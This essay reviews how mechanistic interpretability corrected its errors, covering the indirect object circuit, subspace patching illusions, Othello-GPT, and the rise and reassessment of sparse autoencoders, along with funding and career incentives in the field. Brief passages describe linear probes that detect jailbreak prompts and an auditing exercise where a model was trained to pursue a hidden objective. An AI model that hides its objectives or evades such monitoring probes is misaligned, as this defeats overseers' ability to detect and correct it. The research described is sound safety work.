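The third explanation came 20 months after the first. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use the dispute as their lead example of why the field needs better checks, and blame the contradiction on inconsistent methods. The three teams did use different methods of analysis, but they studied the same task and architecture. The deeper problem was that the first two teams each found a pattern that fitted their theory and lacked a test strong enough to show the theory was incomplete.

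### The indirect object circuit

The second case involves a real language model, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with public weights. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (November 2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues explained how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right completion is "Mary", the indirect object.

The researchers found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and "Mary" scored higher in 99.3% of them.

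Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by switching off every head outside it and measuring how much of the logit difference remained, a measure they call faithfulness. They switched off each head by replacing its output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, a technique called mean ablation. The circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference, but they acknowledged that it failed their most demanding tests.

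The choice of average matters a lot. *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, a companion post on LessWrong, describes an earlier mistake that the researchers caught themselves. They had first averaged over sentences from the task itself, which all repeat a name, so the averages still contained the information that some name had appeared twice. As a result, switching off the heads that detect repetition seemed to make little difference.

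Redwood Research, where most of the authors worked, then developed a stricter test and published it on the forums in 2022 as *Causal Scrubbing*. A hypothesis about a circuit implies that some differences between inputs shouldn't matter. If the early head in the induction example records only the previous token, then replacing its output with its output on any other text that has the same previous token shouldn't change the behaviour. Causal scrubbing makes every replacement of this kind that the hypothesis allows and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

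Variengien applied it to his own team's circuit and posted the results as a comment. When he kept the circuit's heads and left the model's other main components, its MLP layers, untouched, the model retained 50% of its logit difference. When he kept only the direct connections between heads inside the circuit, it retained 22%. The results varied widely from sentence to sentence, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. But with 100 samples, the uncertainty in each average is only about six points, so the drop from 87% is much too large to be noise.

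Variengien gave two reasons for the drop. Values from another specific sentence disrupt the model more than averages do. Causal scrubbing also tests individual paths between heads, whereas the original test still let a name mover receive correct information through routes outside the hypothesis. He concluded that the circuit was probably one of the best small descriptions of the behaviour, but many other paths mattered too. He considered the explanation worse than he had thought, though not bad enough to "strongly question the claims from the paper".

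On a fair reading, the heads do roughly what Wang and colleagues said, but the 87% figure overstates how complete the circuit is as an explanation. A percentage like this depends on the test as well as the circuit, so it means little unless the author names the test.

Others found smaller problems. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, the blogger ronakrm ran the model on all nine million sentences that fit one set of the paper's templates and names, and looked at the full range of results instead of the average. The model failed on a noticeable share of the names, including "Lisa". Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the circuit still explains the behaviour when the prompt format changes.

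Few readers are likely to come across Variengien's result, because the 50% and 22% figures appear only in the comments on the companion post. The post's main text mentions that its authors now consider causal scrubbing a more robust test. The authors did correct the post when a commenter noticed a wrong name in one of its example sentences. Even basic facts can differ between versions of a paper. ICLR's web page for *Interpretability in the Wild* still describes a circuit of 28 heads.

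The circuit has meanwhile become a standard reference point. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes the task as one of the most studied in the field. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026) summarises the original roles of the heads and notes that later work has built on them, but its summary doesn't mention the lower figures.

### An illusion in subspace patching

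The subspace dispute was about a method, so it potentially affected many results. Ordinary activation patching replaces a component's whole output, while subspace patching replaces only the part along one or a few chosen directions, to test whether they represent a particular feature. Researchers often find these directions by training, using methods such as distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023.

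Georg Lange, Aleksandar Makelov and Neel Nanda first described in a forum post how patching a direction can go wrong. Their full paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (November 2023), showed that patching a direction can change the output as if it had changed the feature, even though the model does not normally use that direction to produce its output.

An activation with just two numbers, (x, y), shows how this can happen. x records the feature as +1 or −1, but no later part of the model uses it. y affects the output but is always zero in normal use. A researcher patches along the diagonal direction (1, 1), from an input with activation (1, 0) into a run with activation (−1, 0). The two activations differ by (2, 0), and the component of that difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1), so y is now 1 and the output changes.

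The patch along the diagonal direction used information from a part of the activation that has no effect on the output to switch on a pathway that is normally dormant. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the direction represents the feature and controls the output. Training makes this mistake more likely, because it searches for whichever direction changes the output most. Makelov and colleagues discussed what further evidence could show that a direction is genuine, and they did not conclude that subspace patching is useless.

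Two months later, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also covered some intuitive and desirable explanations. They also argued that the illusions found in practice were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. But they credited the original paper with having "undoubtedly pushed the field of interpretability forward".

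The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest, since neither denies that a patch can have the effect in the two-number case. They disagree about when the effect should count against an explanation and how often it misleads researchers who use the method properly. More experiments could settle how often it misleads them, but when it should count against an explanation depends partly on what people want the explanation for. A reader who finds only one of the papers will get a one-sided view. The reply's title identifies the original paper, but the original's abstract does not mention the reply.

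### Othello-GPT

The fourth case had the clearest outcome. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022; ICLR 2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. The model learned only to predict legal next moves and never saw a board or the rules, yet the researchers could recover the state of the board from its activations. This suggested that the model had built an internal representation of the game instead of memorising sequences.

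Li and colleagues used probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations, did badly, but non-linear probes, which are small neural networks, did well. This suggested that the model stored the board in a non-linear form. That would have been a problem for the field, which often treats features as directions and therefore as linear.

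Nanda reported in a blog post that the board was stored linearly after all. He and his colleagues published the finding in September 2023 as *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The original probes had looked for each disc's colour, black or white, but the model represents whether the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent.

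A linear probe failed to recover a disc's colour because colour depends on the product of two variables. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when m × t = +1 and white when m × t = −1. A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, and because the players alternate, m alone gives almost no information about colour. A non-linear probe succeeded because it can multiply them. A linear probe works if it is trained to predict m instead of colour.

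Nanda and his colleagues used the weights that Li and colleagues had released, so a difference between models could not explain the different result. The correction also strengthened the original paper's main claim, since a simple representation is better evidence than one that only a complicated probe can find. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later retested the claim with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and all of them learned the layout of the board. They cite both the original paper and the follow-up in the first lines of their abstract, so their readers learn about both.

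### How the corrections compare

| Case | Original | Challenge | Time between them | Who did the work | How a later reader might find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations | February 2023; ICML 2023 | December 2023; ICML 2024 | 10 months, and another 10 to the reconciliation | Two other teams | Through later papers; the original abstract and conclusion don't mention the dispute |
| Indirect object circuit | November 2022; ICLR 2023 | Forum comment | About a year at most | A co-author | In the comments under a companion post |
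| Subspace patching | November 2023; ICLR 2024 | January 2024 preprint | 2 months | A group including a developer of the criticised method | Through the reply, whose title names the original |
| Othello-GPT | October 2022; ICLR 2023 | Blog post, then a paper in September 2023 | 11 months at most | Other researchers, using the original weights | Through later papers that cite both |

These corrections were quick, given that a conference paper can take most of a year to write, submit and present. They were quick probably mainly because the models were small and public. Anyone with modest computing resources could train the permutation networks or download GPT-2 small. Many of the researchers also released their code.

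A small group of people did much of the work of finding and correcting errors. Nanda co-wrote the matrix explanation that Stander and colleagues challenged, helped to identify the subspace illusion, and corrected the Othello result. Lawrence Chan co-wrote both the matrix explanation and the causal scrubbing post. People who know each other can get quick answers about code and may find it easier to disagree politely. But they are also likely to share assumptions, and the field can't rely on a few people to find the errors in hundreds of new papers a year.

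The final step, making corrections easy to find and cite, was the weakest. Other papers could cite a correction published as a paper, and search engines could find it. Variengien's comment had neither advantage, although it contained the most direct evidence about one of the field's best-known results. Lan and colleagues argue that such findings are often "buried, scattered" across forum posts, Twitter threads, Discord servers and private messages, and they propose a shared platform to store them.

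### What the cases show about peer review

All four original papers passed peer review at ICML or ICLR, and so did the challenge to the matrix explanation. Reviewers could hardly have caught the main problems. A reviewer would have had to know some group theory, train the networks and look at individual neurons to discover that they tracked cosets. The indirect object project partly inspired causal scrubbing, so the method was not available when Wang and colleagues did their experiments.

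Peer review improved the indirect object paper. One ICLR reviewer pointed out that the paper defined the task misleadingly. An early version implied that the model should complete the sentence with "Mary", but the experiments only measured whether "Mary" scored higher than "John". The distinction matters because the model gave the right name an average probability of just 49%. The programme chairs also told the authors to discuss the limitations more critically and tone down overstated claims.

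This account comes from someone who helped the authors respond to their reviewers and later assessed the work for LessWrong's annual review. The reviewer's criticisms helped improve this person's opinion of academic peer review. Another commenter considered the paper one of the best interpretability papers of 2022 but found it hard to read, and guessed that trying to satisfy reviewers had made it worse.

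Peer review helped with problems that a careful reader could find by reading the paper. It also gave other researchers a reason to run new experiments, because they could publish the results. For example, Stander and colleagues published an ICML paper disputing another ICML paper.

We can't tell from any of this how often published results in the field are wrong. The four cases are well known because somebody found a problem and other people paid attention. The list leaves out errors that nobody has noticed and errors that someone noticed but never wrote up. The intervals in the table also make correction look faster than it is, because an error from 2023 that takes ten years to find can't be included until 2033.

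The cases also can't show whether peer-reviewed papers are more reliable than forum posts. That would require comparing similar results published in each place, and most of these results appeared in both. All four cases involved models that outsiders could examine, and they began before the surge in submissions that Arditi and colleagues describe. A team is much less likely to spend months checking an obscure workshop paper from 2026.

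A better estimate would require taking a random sample of papers, including ones that nobody cites, and paying people to repeat the experiments. They would also have to run tests that the original papers did not include. Only rerunning Stander and colleagues' interventions would have confirmed their results without revealing that a network with a different mechanism could produce similar ones.

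## Sparse autoencoders: how the field took up a method and revised its view

A weakness in a popular method can affect every paper that uses it, whereas a mistaken claim about one circuit mostly harms the papers that build on it. From late 2023, sparse autoencoders were probably the most popular method in mechanistic interpretability. For more than a year, researchers judged them mainly by scores that turned out to be poor measures of whether they worked. Tests in 2025 exposed the problem, and some leading users of the method cut back their work on it.

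### How a sparse autoencoder works

Because of superposition, a single neuron in a network often responds to several unrelated features. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to separate the features again. Researchers train it on the activations of the model they are studying, usually from one layer. An encoder turns each activation x into a much longer list of numbers z, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

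z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of weights, and b and b_enc are constant terms. Each number in z is called a latent. Each latent has its own direction, which is one column of W_dec. The reconstruction x̂ is b plus the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its latent. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one feature of the model.

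That is only plausible if a few latents are enough to describe any one input. The classic loss function therefore charges for using them:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of all the latents' values multiplied by a coefficient, λ. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the latents smaller.

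Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for how French a text is and the second for how much it reads like legal writing. A French contract gives x = (3, 4). The autoencoder has three latents: "French" with direction (1, 0), "legal" with direction (0, 1), and "French legal text" with direction (0.6, 0.8). The constants are zero and λ is 0.4.

| Latents used | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
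|---|---|---|---|---|
| French = 3, legal = 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| French legal text = 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| French legal text = 4.8 | (2.88, 3.84) | 0.04 | 1.92 | 1.96 |

Because of the penalty, training favours the last row, which reports 4.8 when the true value is 5. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, redesigned the encoder to address side effects of the penalty. Another common solution, TopK, drops the penalty, keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) uses TopK to study a transformer trained on recordings of neural activity.

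The table also shows that the autoencoder gets a lower loss by combining "French" and "legal", even if the model handles them separately. The "legal" latent then stays at zero for French contracts, so a researcher using it to find legal texts would miss them. Researchers call this failure feature absorption, and Lan and colleagues want auditors to check for it. A low loss shows that the autoencoder's description is short and accurate, but the model may not use the same concepts.

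### From two papers to a research programme

The idea behind sparse autoencoders dates back at least to 1996, when the neuroscientists Olshausen and Field used sparse coding to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond. Yun and colleagues applied a related method to transformers in 2021, and the Conjecture team published its forum post on artificial data in 2022.

Interest grew quickly after two papers in the autumn of 2023. In September, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, including Lee Sharkey from the Conjecture project, released *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). On 4 October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. The paper reported many interpretable features in a one-layer transformer.

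Two teams reported similar success within weeks of each other, which made the method look robust, though the teams were not completely independent. Cunningham and colleagues thank Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to the Anthropic paper, for feedback on an earlier version of theirs. Their acknowledgements also show how such a project could be done without a university lab. One author had an Open Philanthropy grant, another had money from the Long Term Future Fund, and MATS had helped a third. OpenAI gave them model credits, and CoreWeave provided computing resources through EleutherAI.

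Follow-up work began quickly. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* started as a public comment on the Anthropic article and came with training code and the weights of several autoencoders. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to do more basic science on sparse autoencoders and to scale them to larger models. During 2024, Anthropic trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI trained them on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released a set of them for its open Gemma 2 models.

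Researchers had no list of a language model's true features to check the latents against, so they used substitutes such as the loss. On the Transformer Circuits Thread, Tom Conerly and colleagues described a better training method but acknowledged that they "didn't grapple with loss not being the ultimate objective we care about".

Another substitute was "loss recovered", which measures how well the model still predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstructions replace its activations. A discussion in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* explains why a high score is easy to get. Suppose the model's normal prediction loss is 3 and replacing the activations with zeros raises it to 11. If the reconstructions raise it to 3.4, the score is 1 − 0.4/8, or 95%. A rise of 0.4 is a serious deterioration for a language model, but the score compares it with the much larger damage from zeroing out a whole layer.

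In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a 2025 forum post, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels call sparse autoencoders the "hot topic" of the previous year and a half and say that relatively few studies had rigorously compared them with standard alternatives. Nobody appears to have counted what share of the field worked on them. The person who started a LessWrong thread titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE "dead salmon news"* guessed half, and doubted that so many talented people could have been mistaken. This argument is weaker because many of those researchers had read the same two papers and used the same scores, so they did not all choose the method independently.

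### Good scores on random networks

The "dead salmon" in the thread's title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a dead fish seemed to show brain activity because the researchers had deliberately left out a statistical correction. The equivalent test for an interpretability method is to run it on a network with random weights. This is a null baseline, because the network has learned nothing and there should be nothing to find.

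In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues, working at the University of Bristol, studied Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At each size, they trained autoencoders on the trained model and on several versions with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with noise that had the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token. A third used the model's starting weights, from before any training. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

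Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the activation had dimensions, with 32 active at once. The team sampled 100 latents from each and scored them with a standard automated procedure. A language model read passages in which a latent was active and wrote an explanation of what activated it. It then used the explanation to judge whether tokens marked in other passages had activated the latent. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the model ranks a random correctly marked example above a random incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

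For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction quality was often similar too. A high average score therefore can't show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

Heap and colleagues also found that latents in later layers of the trained model tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In the random networks, latents responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. The scores did not capture this difference. An explanation such as "active on the word *file*" is easy to write and test, so a trivial latent can earn a high score.

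Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on autoencoders in 2024, blamed the evaluation methods. In a response quoted on the *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* thread, he said he was willing to bet that latents from random networks were much worse than those from real language models. The token results support him. According to another contributor's summary on the thread, Samuel Marks, Adam Karvonen and others replied on Twitter that the results were valid but partly explained by the scoring procedure.

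The paper's title changed in a similar direction. The paper first appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. By the time it was presented at ICLR in 2026, it had its present title, which is about a fault in the metrics and doesn't mention autoencoders.

Heap and colleagues cite two earlier versions of this experiment. In the first, reported in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on their one-layer model with random weights and put the resulting features online. Many features were active on a single token, such as "span" or "nature". The team could not make much sense of the others, and concluded that training gives a model a richer structure than the text alone would produce. In the second, from 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure about chess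 from trained transformers than from random ones.

Both earlier tests were encouraging, but neither covered a large language model. Heap and colleagues agree with Anthropic that the gap between trained and random scores is clear in small models, but found that it narrowed as the models grew. Researchers needed to repeat the original check when they moved to larger models, and the check had not become routine. It was also easy to miss, since it takes up one paragraph of a very long web article.

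### Losing to simpler methods

An autoencoder might be useful even if its scores are unreliable. To find out, researchers had to compare it with the best simple method on a practical task.

Some of these comparisons were informal. In *StefanHex's Shortform*, a researcher described a weekend experiment with k-means, an old algorithm that sorts activations into clusters and replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster. K-means reproduced 72–87% of the variation in the activations, about as much as basic sparse autoencoders but less than better ones. Engels and Karvonen pointed out errors in the first version, mainly a different definition of the variation explained. The author corrected the post and concluded that the result was not evidence for or against autoencoders.

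In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues made a much larger comparison using probes. An ordinary linear probe uses every dimension of an activation, while an autoencoder probe uses the values of a few latents. If latents correspond to real concepts, autoencoder probes should be less prone to error when the training data are scarce, mislabelled or different from the test data. Across a wide variety of datasets, they occasionally did better than the alternatives, but not consistently. Adding them to a collection of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve results either.

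The two lead authors did the project in Neel Nanda's group at MATS and had first posted more favourable results from an earlier stage of it. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that the advantage they kept seeing would disappear once they searched hard for a strong alternative. For example, one latent seemed good at exposing mislabelled sentences in a grammar dataset, but they could get similar results on data quality without an autoencoder.

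In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team published its own negative results on the forums. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, a chat model with nine billion parameters. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. The test set included jailbreaks (prompts worded to get round a model's safety training) that were new to the probes, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The team expected autoencoder probes to handle these differences from the training data better, because a probe that used only a few meaningful latents should pick up fewer misleading patterns.

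Instead, the ordinary linear probe generalized better, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new data. A probe that used one latent fit even the training data poorly, and one that used about 20 did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

To test whether the autoencoder was losing relevant information, the team also trained linear probes on its reconstructions. On the new data, these probes had an AUROC 0.048 lower than probes trained on the original activations, or 0.039 lower after the extra training. On familiar data, the difference was at most 0.0024. The reconstructions had evidently lost information that mattered most for unfamiliar prompts.

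Autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues clean up their data. One of the best latents for recognising harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions and the harmful one only instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed such differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. The results therefore understate the autoencoder's contribution, though Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws by examining the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe.

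Google DeepMind's team then made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It planned to spend more time on work such as comparing models before and after a change in training and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. Smith and colleagues stressed that the probing results alone would not have justified the change. They also cited other groups' failures in steering models and removing dangerous knowledge, flaws in the autoencoders themselves, and the shortage of convincing successes. They suspected that the field had put too much effort into the method, though they did not call it useless.

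These studies are not fully independent, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both the probing paper and the DeepMind post. Their agreement is still notable because both had helped to develop the method. Heap and colleagues and the researchers behind AxBench, a test of methods for steering models, were separate university groups. *Methodological disaster zone*, an essay on a Stanford website, recounts that autoencoders did worse on AxBench than even simple alternatives.

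### What the failures count against

Marks, who works at Anthropic, disputed the interpretation of the DeepMind results. In a Twitter exchange he copied to the Alignment Forum, he argued that even an autoencoder that divided activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better probes. In his view, the experiment tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts. If "harmful intent" is a loose mixture of many concepts, a probe with 20 latents can't use all of them as a linear probe can.

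Smith and colleagues had already conceded part of this. In hindsight, they were unsure whether even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data, and they could not tell whether their autoencoder had missed the concept or the model had no such concept. But Nanda replied to Marks that detecting harmful requests is a task people care about. He would have accepted an autoencoder that came close to the probe, and he thought a large gap suggested that the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts.

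For a team deciding what to work on next, Nanda's argument is stronger, because if the latents don't match the distinctions safety researchers need, the practical problem is the same whatever the reason. Marks is right that such a mismatch is weaker evidence about whether autoencoders describe the model correctly.

Marks's defense of autoencoders is also uncomfortable for the rest of the field. He counts a linear probe as a method outside interpretability when people use it only as a classifier and ignore its direction. When such a simple tool does better, he thinks researchers should lower their expectations of interpretability as a whole, rather than of autoencoders in particular.

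Marks lowered his expectations of SHIFT, a technique he developed with colleagues. They trained a classifier to predict people's professions from short biographies, using data in which profession was correlated with gender. A person then looked through the latents and removed those that seemed to represent gender, so the classifier had to rely on other information. Another researcher later matched the result by deleting gendered words. In *All of Sam Marks's Comments + Replies*, Marks accepted the criticism and acknowledged that the task had been easier than he expected. He still thinks interpretability could help when nobody can collect data that separates the wanted cue from the unwanted one.

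Something similar happened with the first reported use of autoencoders on a problem a company had encountered. Benchify wanted a language model to write software tests without regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Researchers used an autoencoder to detect when the model was about to write one and steered it away. Marks called this a big milestone if true, and noted that the company had already tried simpler approaches. Then a reader asked about rejection sampling, generating several answers and discarding any that contain a regular expression. Karvonen, who had worked on the project, replied that it was a strong baseline they "hadn't considered".

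A commenter on Sharkey's post *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* found the failure of sparse autoencoders unsurprising and argued that the long delay in recognising it should have caused more discussion of how the field does science. The commenter also saw an irony in the field's name. Olah had chosen "mechanistic" partly to set his work apart from saliency methods, and the field already had a well-known warning about the same problem from 2018, when Adebayo and colleagues showed that some of those methods gave similar pictures for trained and random networks.

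The complaint is fair about comparisons with simple methods on practical tasks. Linear probes take little compute and NLP researchers had used them for years, yet about 16 months passed between *Towards Monosemanticity* and the first version of Kantamneni and colleagues' paper. In that time, researchers at three large companies scaled up sparse autoencoders. The complaint is less fair about tests on random networks, because Anthropic included one in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

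There is also a good case that the field corrected itself. Its own members ran many of the critical tests and published the results. DeepMind's post contained results that the team didn't think would make a good paper, so the field might never have seen them if it published only papers. LessWrong's moderators gave the post extra prominence, partly, they said, because it reported negative results and a change of mind. Conferences also accepted critical papers, including Kantamneni and colleagues' at ICML 2025 and Heap and colleagues' at ICLR 2026.

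How much the 2025 results should change someone's view of sparse autoencoders depends on what they had hoped autoencoders would do. Marks suggested that many people had wanted them to support "enumerative safety", a plan to make a complete and accurate catalogue of what a model represents and check it for danger. The results are very bad for that plan. They are less damaging to the view Marks had always held, that autoencoders are a way to sort activations into roughly meaningful groups.

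### The method in 2026

Later tests have strengthened the case against the original hopes. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) tests autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Artificial data may differ importantly from a language model's activations, but a method that misses more than 90% of the features in a controlled test is unlikely to produce a complete catalogue in a real model. The paper also finds that, on real models, autoencoders with parts fixed at random perform nearly as well as trained ones.

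Researchers have also improved the tests. SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, measures autoencoders on several practical tasks as well as on reconstruction. They found that better scores on the older proxy metrics didn't reliably lead to better practical results. SAEBench soon became the standard set of tests. Chanin then audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeating the measurements on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, comparing the scores with the truth on artificial data, and checking whether each score could tell a well-trained autoencoder from a poorly trained one.

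Two of the metrics failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and Chanin recommends against using them. One is based on the same idea as SHIFT, removing latents to make a classifier ignore a misleading cue. The other measures whether removing the latents for one concept leaves other concepts unaffected. He thinks the field had underestimated how noisy the remaining metrics were. Some of the progress researchers reported on SAEBench may therefore have been due to chance.

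Google DeepMind has since extended its change of direction to interpretability in general. Its essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should stop aiming to fully reverse-engineer models and judge their progress by results on safety-relevant tasks. The forum post *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability takes a lot of resources and now has to compete with methods that don't require examining a model's internals. The post argues that only interpretability work that outperforms those methods will survive, and that this work may not produce any understanding.

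That is a real risk, since a linear probe can detect harmful requests almost perfectly without explaining how the model recognises them. But researchers who pursue understanding for its own sake still need a way to tell when they have achieved it, and the scores they used in 2023 and 2024 could not distinguish a trained model from noise. Practical tasks are an imperfect measure, but a method is unlikely to do well on them by chance.

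Sharkey, who had worked on the method since 2022, reached a more radical conclusion. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (June 2025), he described the field's current approach as being in "crisis". He hopes to replace it with parameter decomposition, which divides a model's weights instead of its activations. Readers immediately asked why the new method would not have similar problems, such as one large component that nobody can explain. Sharkey described his ideas as early.

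Many people still use sparse autoencoders. Chanin calls them a core tool for studying language models, and related methods that connect latents across layers are central to Anthropic's more recent work on circuits. Smith and colleagues expected them to remain useful for exploring a dataset or investigating strange behaviour, when a researcher doesn't yet know what to look for and so can't train a probe.

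Model auditing is the most important example. In an exercise published in March 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of investigators to find it. Autoencoders looked useful for this, but so did searching the model's training data by meaning, which doesn't require access to the model's internals. Marks took that as another reason to think interpretability beats simpler methods on fewer tasks than he had believed.

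## Careers, credit and the division of work

Researchers choose projects partly to help them get their next job or grant. Companies, charities and mentors care less about publication counts than universities do, which has allowed many people in mechanistic interpretability to publish quickly and report failures that a conference might have rejected. It has also given a lot of influence to a small group of people who know each other, some of whom overlooked academic work very close to their own.

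### Jobs, grants and reputation

The reward that pays best is a job at an AI company. According to Transformer, the average stipend for a computer science PhD is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Nobody appears to have studied whom interpretability teams hire or why, but a prominent result on a subject the company cares about seems to help. For example, Hoagy Cunningham was first author of one of the two 2023 papers that made sparse autoencoders popular, a project supported by charitable grants and donated computing. By 2025, Cunningham was a co-author of Anthropic's main papers on circuits. The 2023 paper had also appeared at ICLR, so it's hard to say how much the academic credential mattered.

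A company employee with a steady salary has little to lose from reporting an honest negative result, provided it doesn't embarrass the company. Google DeepMind's post about its failures with sparse autoencoders is an example. But the employer has a large say in which problems matter. In *NEMI 2025 Notes*, an attendee's account of that year's New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, Merck (2025) describes a long conversation with researchers from Goodfire, which sells interpretability as a service. They seemed to work mostly on models of images and biological data, and much less on reasoning models. Merck guessed that this reflected the market for the service.

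Company researchers can publish without waiting for a conference, but they may first need their employer's permission. Transformer reports that DeepMind and OpenAI began around 2022 to restrict what their staff could publish, when they were starting to turn their research into products.

Non-profits and independent researchers depend on grants. Government agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so most of the money comes from donors who worry about advanced AI. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on "navigating transformative AI", a category that covers far more than interpretability. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, the publication that reported the figure.

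The same donors also support university research. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the experiments for *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* on computing clusters at Harvard and the University of Chicago. Three of the five authors had grants from OpenAI, and two of those three also had money from Open Philanthropy and other charities. Professors and independent researchers may therefore be trying to convince the same donors that their work matters.

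Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". This is his opinion, and nobody seems to have tested it against grant records. But Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are much more sympathetic to the field, also expect that many researchers would leave and some funding could disappear if the alignment community lost faith in it. Researchers who depend on grants therefore have a reason to pursue ideas that grantmakers already favor and to keep quiet when those ideas fail, even though donors trying to prevent a disaster should want to hear about the failures.

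Training programmes reward speed. A MATS scholar has about ten weeks to produce something that will impress the next employer or funder, so a small project on the mentor's agenda is safer than an ambitious one. Scholars can still publish negative results. Kantamneni and Engels worked on their critical study of autoencoder probes in a MATS group, and it became an ICML paper. But they were testing the field's most fashionable method, and a failed attempt at something little known would probably have done much less for their careers.

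Personal acquaintance matters too. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for a new team, told Transformer that it was "so much easier" to consider someone he already knew than a stranger he had to vet. A mentor or former colleague knows things that a list of papers doesn't show, such as whether a person looks hard for flaws in their own results. But newcomers have to get to know the right people, and may start to agree with them. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with AI safety researchers from March 2023 to February 2024, reports that four interviewees thought too many people in the movement simply adopted the views of its leading figures. The interviewer did not seek a representative sample, and the topic did not come up in every interview.

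On the forums, researchers can build a reputation within days, because readers vote and comment as soon as a post appears. This encourages people to release early results and to write about whatever others are already discussing. A replication gets attention if the original was famous. But the credit is less secure than in academia. A commenter on David Krueger's argument for academic publishing warned that researchers who only post on LessWrong get fewer citations and risk having their ideas stolen.

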